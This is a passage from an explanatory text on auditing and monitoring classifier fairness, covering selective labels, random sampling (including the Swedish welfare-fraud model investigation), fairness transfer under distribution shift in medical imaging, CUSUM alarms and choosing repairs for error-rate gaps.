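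The method needs many cases per judge, assigned nearly at random. It also assumes that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release, and that the trend across judges continues up to a release rate of 100%. Because misconduct includes new arrests, any bias in policing remains in the corrected labels.

### Approving or inspecting people at random

Random selection avoids most of these assumptions. A lender can approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, and an agency can inspect a few randomly chosen people whom its model hasn't flagged. Everyone then has a known chance of selection, so the weights are exact and unrecorded factors can't distort them.

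Suppose a lender approves some applicants from group B, 6,000 of whom repay, and its rule would refuse another 10,000. The lender gives loans to a random 500 of those 10,000, and 200 repay. Each of the 500 represents 20 people, so about 4,000 of the 10,000 would have repaid. The rule therefore approves 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 applicants who would repay, an estimated TPR of 60%, with a 95% interval of about 3 points either side. The 500 records, each given a weight of 20, can also help train the next model on applicants who were missing from earlier training data.

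To collect this random sample, the lender has to accept 300 defaults. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that few lenders have such a sample because collecting one means lending to high-risk applicants. A lender can reduce its losses by making the loans small, but people who repay a small loan might not have repaid a large one. It can also sample more heavily from applicants just below its threshold, provided that it records each applicant's probability of selection and gives everyone else some chance of being selected. Random inspections cost a welfare agency less than random lending costs a lender, but they burden people who have given no cause for suspicion.

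#### Sweden's social insurance agency

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a machine learning model to select claims for investigation, including claims for a benefit that compensates parents who stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes how journalists obtained the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017 into this benefit. The model had chosen 5,082 of the cases, and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random. Positive here means that the application contained a mistake, so a false positive is someone who was investigated despite making no mistake.

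Neither set of cases could have given the FPR alone. The model's cases included nobody whom it had left alone. The model flagged only about 0.5% of the 977,730 applicants, so a random sample of 1,047 would contain only about five people it had flagged. The journalists therefore counted each group's wrongful flags in the model's cases and used the random cases to estimate how many people in the group had made no mistake:

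A group's false positive rate (FPR) is the number of wrongful flags in the group divided by the product of 977,730, the group's share of the random cases, and the share of people in those cases who made no mistake.

Among people who had made no mistake, women were more than 1.7 times as likely as men to be flagged. The ratio was 2.4 for people with a foreign background compared with other applicants, and more than 3 for people without a degree and for those with below-median incomes. In the random cases, women made no more mistakes than men.

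Only the random cases showed how many innocent people in each group the model had not flagged. An audit of flagged cases alone would have given a different impression, because flags on people with a foreign background were correct 1.2 times as often as flags on other people. This might suggest that the model was biased in their favour.

The random sample was large enough for these comparisons. Men made up 44% of it, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 47%. That uncertainty alone would put the ratio for women between roughly 1.5 and 1.9. The calculation assumes that investigators judged random and flagged cases by the same standard. The journalists couldn't study combinations such as women with a foreign background, because the data listed each characteristic separately. They also didn't have the model, so they couldn't tell whether its training sample caused the gaps.

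The agency's own fairness procedure also used random cases, but its tolerance was very loose. A group passed if its share of the flagged cases was more than half and less than double its share of the random cases, and the two shares differed by no more than 30 percentage points. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model could have selected nearly four times as many women as men and still passed. The agency didn't dispute the journalists' calculations, but argued that being selected is no disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision.

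Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. According to its decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the welfare agency stopped using the model that summer. IMY closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency says it withdrew the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. It had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now send it data on parents' absences from work, which it expects to be fairly accurate.

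## Checking error rates after the classifier is in use

Even a random sample with correct labels represents only the people a classifier served when the developer drew the sample. A lender may later expand into another region, or a hospital may buy a model trained on another hospital's patients. True positive rates that were equal across groups can then become unequal, even though the classifier has not changed.

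### Which changes alter the rates

In the running example, the lender approves everyone with an x above 0, and both groups have a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 16%. Suppose the lender keeps that threshold while group B changes.

| Change in group B | TPR in B | FPR in B | Approved borrowers in B who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| B grows from 10% to 40% of applicants | 84% | 16% | 16% |
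| B's base rate falls from 50% to 20% | 84% | 16% | 43% |
| Applicants with short credit histories rise from a fifth of B to half | 75% | 17.5% | 19% |
| Everyone's x in B falls by 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 9% |

The fourth row assumes that the classifier approves 90% of repayers with long credit histories and 60% of those with short ones. B's TPR is at first 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%, or 84%. When half of B's repayers have short histories, it is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60%, or 75%. The classifier treats each kind of applicant exactly as before, but B now has more of the hard cases. (For defaulters, the approval rates are 15% and 20%.)

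A change in group shares doesn't affect the error rates, because each rate is calculated within one group. A change in the base rate alone doesn't affect them either, because the TPR is calculated only from repayers and the FPR only from defaulters. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that equalized odds still holds after such a change, while other fairness criteria may not. The TPR gap remains zero, but the lender still has a problem because 43% of B's approved borrowers now default.

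When a group's base rate changes, the mix of people who repay usually changes too, and this can change the TPR. Of every 100 people in B who would have repaid, 84 were above the threshold and 16 below it. Suppose a recession causes half of those 16 to default. Then 92 repayers remain, and the TPR rises from 84% to 91% even though the lender's decisions are the same as before. Similarly, if the number of older women rises, the rates for older women stay the same, but the mix of cases among women as a whole changes.

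### Evidence from hospitals

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues trained ten versions of a model on 12,024 American cases to recognise 26 common skin conditions. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 1 percentage point on other American cases and 13 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. A prediction counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three, so these are not TPR gaps.

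To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues compared the two sets of cases one component at a time, after weighting them to match on whatever influences that component. The patients' ages differed, and three conditions differed in frequency among people of the same age and sex. The photographs also differed among patients with the same condition, age and sex. Equalized odds is certain to carry over only if people with the same label and group have the same distribution of features in both places, and here they did not. The test is better at finding differences than at ruling them out, because a small sample can miss them.

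In their second experiment, they used the records of 17,641 patients in a Boston hospital's general intensive care units to train, tune and test a model that predicted who would stay longer than three days. They then adjusted its predictions to equalise error rates across age groups. The adjustment reduced the accuracy gap in those units from 7 points to 0.8. Among 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units, it increased the equalized-odds gap from 5 points to 16.

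Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested transfer on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on MIMIC, covering four diagnostic labels, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, and tested them on images from five other collections. Models with a higher AUROC on MIMIC tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere. Fairness on MIMIC was a less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, the gaps between age groups on MIMIC had a correlation of 0.98 with the gaps elsewhere. For collapsed lung, the correlation for groups defined by sex and race was −0.50, so models that were fairer on MIMIC tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of label and grouping, five had negative correlations and three had weak positive ones.

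In another test, a model trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" had almost the same FPR for women and men on that collection. On MIMIC, women's FPR was 3.2 points higher, which means that the model more often called sick women healthy. Yang and colleagues split such a change into its parts:

new gap = old gap + change in women's rate − change in men's rate.

The false positive rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so a repair should concentrate on women's images. However, the study used thresholds chosen separately for each dataset, so some of its transfer results may reflect a change in threshold as well as a change in patients.

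Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model before seeing data from the new site. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and grouping, the models whose internal features revealed least about patients' demographics had smaller gaps on average than the models that had been fairest on MIMIC. One of the two p-values they report is far smaller than 42 comparisons could produce, so that test probably treated resamples of the same results as independent evidence. The finding could help a developer choose which models to test at a new site, but the developer would still need to test them there.

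#### Newer studies

When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the patients from all the hospitals in their study, the median difference in false positive rate between race groups was 21 points, compared with 12 and 6 within the two hospitals that recorded race. The AUROC difference was not significant within either hospital, but in the pooled data it was significant for 40 of the 117 models. All the Hispanic patients came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients from the other, so the pooled figures partly compared hospitals. An operator with several sites should therefore calculate the rates for each site separately.

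Training on more varied images may help models transfer. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* found that pretraining on synthetic X-rays made fairness gaps on outside datasets 16% smaller on average, but most of the gap remained. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (1 − FPR) at outside sites, while their TPR mostly stayed above 85%. The review does not break these figures down by demographic group, but a model's FPR can rise at outside sites while its TPR stays high, which is a reason to monitor both rates.

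Gaps can also change over time within one health system. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 operations at US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on almost 1.6 million operations. Gaps by race and sex changed during that time, both in the original models and in versions they recalibrated whenever predictions for the whole population became less accurate. Recalibration narrowed some gaps and widened others. This is unsurprising, because adjusting everyone's scores by the same formula has much the same effect as moving a shared threshold, which can't correct a problem confined to one group.

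Some of the quarterly movement must be due to chance. Women had about 3,700 operations a quarter and roughly 1% of patients died, so each quarterly TPR for women is based on fewer than 40 deaths and is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

Outside medicine, *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found that the gap in true positive rate between racial groups varied from about 1 to 8 percentage points across test years and changed most during a simulated recession. The simulation shows how a downturn could affect a credit model, but it doesn't measure how often real models drift this far.

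### A monitoring procedure

Many operators test a system once, at launch. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out that two widely used fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, each report results for a single point in time. A lender that tracks only overall accuracy after launch could miss a growing gap in error rates between groups.

For every decision, the operator should record:

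- the date, site, model version, score, threshold and final decision, including any human override;
- the person's group, where the law allows it, and the main features that distinguish easy cases from hard ones;
- the true outcome, when it became known, and who or what determined it;
- the person's chance of having their outcome checked, so that the operator can weight the records correctly.

Because of selective labels, random approvals or inspections have to continue for as long as the system is in use.

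#### How many positives, and when to raise an alarm

The number of labelled positives in the smallest group determines how quickly an operator can detect a gap. By the sample-size formula given earlier, an operator with 250 positives per group in a reporting period has an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. At a base rate of 7%, finding 250 positives requires labelling about 3,600 people. An operator that gets only 50 positives a month from group B could report every five months instead of monthly.

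The count should be of people, not records. Lotfinia and colleagues randomly reassigned patients' race labels so that any difference between groups was due to chance. When they treated every X-ray as independent, 52% of the tests for differences in false positive rate were significant at the 5% level. When they resampled patients together with all their images, the share fell to 5%.

Repeating an ordinary significance test every month causes the same problem as comparing many groups. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. A better method is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up evidence from successive periods:

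new total = max(0, old total + this month's gap − normal gap − allowance).

The operator raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Suppose the normal gap is zero, the allowance is 2.5 points and the limit is 7. Monthly gaps of 1, 3, 8 and 6 points give totals of 0, 0.5, 6 and 9.5, so the alarm comes in the fourth month. With 250 positives per group each month, this rule would usually detect a new 9-point gap within two months and a 5-point gap in three or four. If the gap stayed at zero, it would give a false alarm about once in ten years. This total detects only gaps that disadvantage group B, so the operator needs a second total for gaps that disadvantage group A.

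In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested CUSUM on artificial records for 16 diseases, with three simulated populations for each. At a middle setting, it detected 40 of the 48 changes they introduced, after an average of 2.5 periods of 1,200 patients each, and gave 27 false alarms. With a stricter limit, it gave 11 false alarms but detected two fewer changes and took slightly longer. False alarms are likely to be more frequent in practice, because real data are less regular.

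All 27 false alarms came from runs with the same random seed, and seven of the eight missed changes came from runs with one other seed. Roy and colleagues concluded that a limit tuned on one population may not suit another. The operator should therefore decide how many false alarms it can tolerate, then set the limit using a stable period from its own system. Tracking the signed gap also helps, because the absolute value that Roy and colleagues used stays above zero by chance alone, especially when groups are small.

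#### While labels are delayed

A lender may need two years to learn whether someone repaid. Defaults become known sooner, so the first labels from a new set of loans come mostly from defaulters. Comparing loans of the same age keeps the lender from mistaking this early excess of defaults for a change in the borrowers. The lender can also use an early sign, such as a payment 90 days late, as a temporary label if it has used older loans to check that the sign predicts default equally well in each group.

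Labels can take longer to arrive for one group than for another. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) argues that the group with the worst combination of small size and slow labels then determines how quickly a system can learn which classifier is fair. If group B makes up 10% of applicants and only half of its labels arrive on time, the lender learns about B as slowly as it would if B made up 5% of applicants and all of its labels arrived on time.

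#### Monitoring without labels

In the meantime, the operator can watch each group's approval rate, scores, features and share of applicants. This can reveal a broken data feed or a new kind of applicant within days. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares how much each feature contributes to the scores in old and new data. This highlights changes that affect the model's behaviour rather than changes in features it hardly uses.

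None of these methods measures the TPR. Suppose B's approval rate falls from 50% to 30%. This could happen because B's base rate fell to 20%, in which case its TPR would still be 84%. It could also happen because x fell by 0.85 for everyone in B, which would reduce the TPR to 56%. To calculate a new base rate from the approval rate, the lender would have to assume that the TPR and FPR had not changed, which is what it is trying to check.

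Other changes cannot be detected in unlabelled data. The recession in the earlier example raised B's TPR to 91% without changing anybody's x, score or decision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites impossibility theorems that limit what anyone can infer about performance and fairness without labels. An alarm from unlabelled data is therefore a reason to collect labels quickly from a random sample of the affected group, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the rates are still equal.

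### Choosing a response to a gap

The operator should first check that the alarm wasn't caused by a faulty data feed or a change in how staff record outcomes. It can then calculate how much of the change in the gap came from each group, as Yang and colleagues did, and repeat the calculation by site and type of case. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* asks whether and when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool, and no general answer exists. An operator can at least decide before launch how large the gap must be for it to send cases to human reviewers while it investigates.

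Moving a threshold is the quickest fix and the easiest to reverse. It suits cases where scores have shifted but each group's AUROC has stayed the same. If x falls by 0.5 for everyone in B, lowering B's threshold to −0.5 restores both the TPR of 84% and the FPR of 16%. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining thresholds before retraining, although they did not test changing them. In Roy and colleagues' artificial data, setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the equalized-odds gap in all 48 runs, from 51 points to 22 on average, while adjusting each group's scores to match its real frequencies narrowed it in only 19.

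Changing the threshold doesn't make a classifier better at distinguishing applicants who will repay from those who will default. When group B has more applicants with short credit histories, lowering its threshold raises its TPR, but the lender also approves more people who will default. Where the law forbids separate thresholds for each group, the operator may still be able to correct the cause of a gap in TPR. For example, if the credit bureau changed its formula in one region, the lender could convert the new scores back to the old scale for everyone there.

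Retraining is the better choice when the classifier ranks a group's members less well than before, or when the relation between features and outcomes has changed. It requires enough labelled records from the new conditions, including records of people whom the current classifier would refuse. Retraining can also create a new TPR gap between groups. If only B's base rate has fallen to 20%, the existing threshold still gives B a TPR of 84%, but retraining to minimize errors would move B's threshold to 0.69 and cut its TPR to 62%. The lender would make fewer losing loans, and would have to decide how much of that saving to give up for equality of opportunity.

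Restricting the classifier to the sites or types of case where it still works preserves its benefits there. For example, a hospital could stop using a model in its cardiac units and keep it in general intensive care. This helps the excluded patients only if human decisions are better for them, so the operator has to measure the TPR and FPR of those decisions too. Excluding a whole demographic group is harder to justify, because its members would lose any benefit from the classifier.

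Withdrawing a classifier makes sense when its errors do serious harm and the operator can't soon find or fix the cause. The withdrawal can be temporary. Davis and colleagues cite a health system that switched off a sepsis model early in the coronavirus pandemic, after a change in patients had increased the model's alerts by 43%. The benefit of withdrawal also depends on the human decisions that replace the classifier. When Amsterdam withdrew Smart Check, it returned to a manual process that had its own biases.

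### Checking a repair for harm to others

Before releasing a repaired classifier, the operator can run it and the old one on the same recent cases while acting only on the old one's decisions. The comparison should cover every group and the main combinations of groups, because a repair aimed at one characteristic can widen the gap between groups defined by another, as reweighting did in Amsterdam.

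Using the same people for both classifiers makes the comparison much more precise, because only the changed decisions matter. If the new classifier approves c repayers whom the old one refused and refuses b whom the old one approved, out of n repayers in the group, then

change in TPR = (c − b) / n,

with a standard error of

√[ b + c − (c − b)² / n ] / n.

Suppose a repair meant to help group B newly refuses 20 of group A's 500 repayers and newly approves 5. A's TPR falls by 3 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 5 points. Testing the two classifiers on separate samples of 500 repayers would give an interval from about a 1.5-point gain to a 7.5-point loss, so the operator could not tell whether the repair had lowered A's TPR.

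The operator should set a limit on such losses in advance, such as 2 points in any group, and require the whole interval to stay within it. This repair would fail that requirement. Each site needs its own check, because the adjustment that worked in the Boston hospital's general units widened the gap in its cardiac units. After releasing the repaired classifier, the operator restarts monitoring with a new CUSUM total and re-estimates the normal gap.
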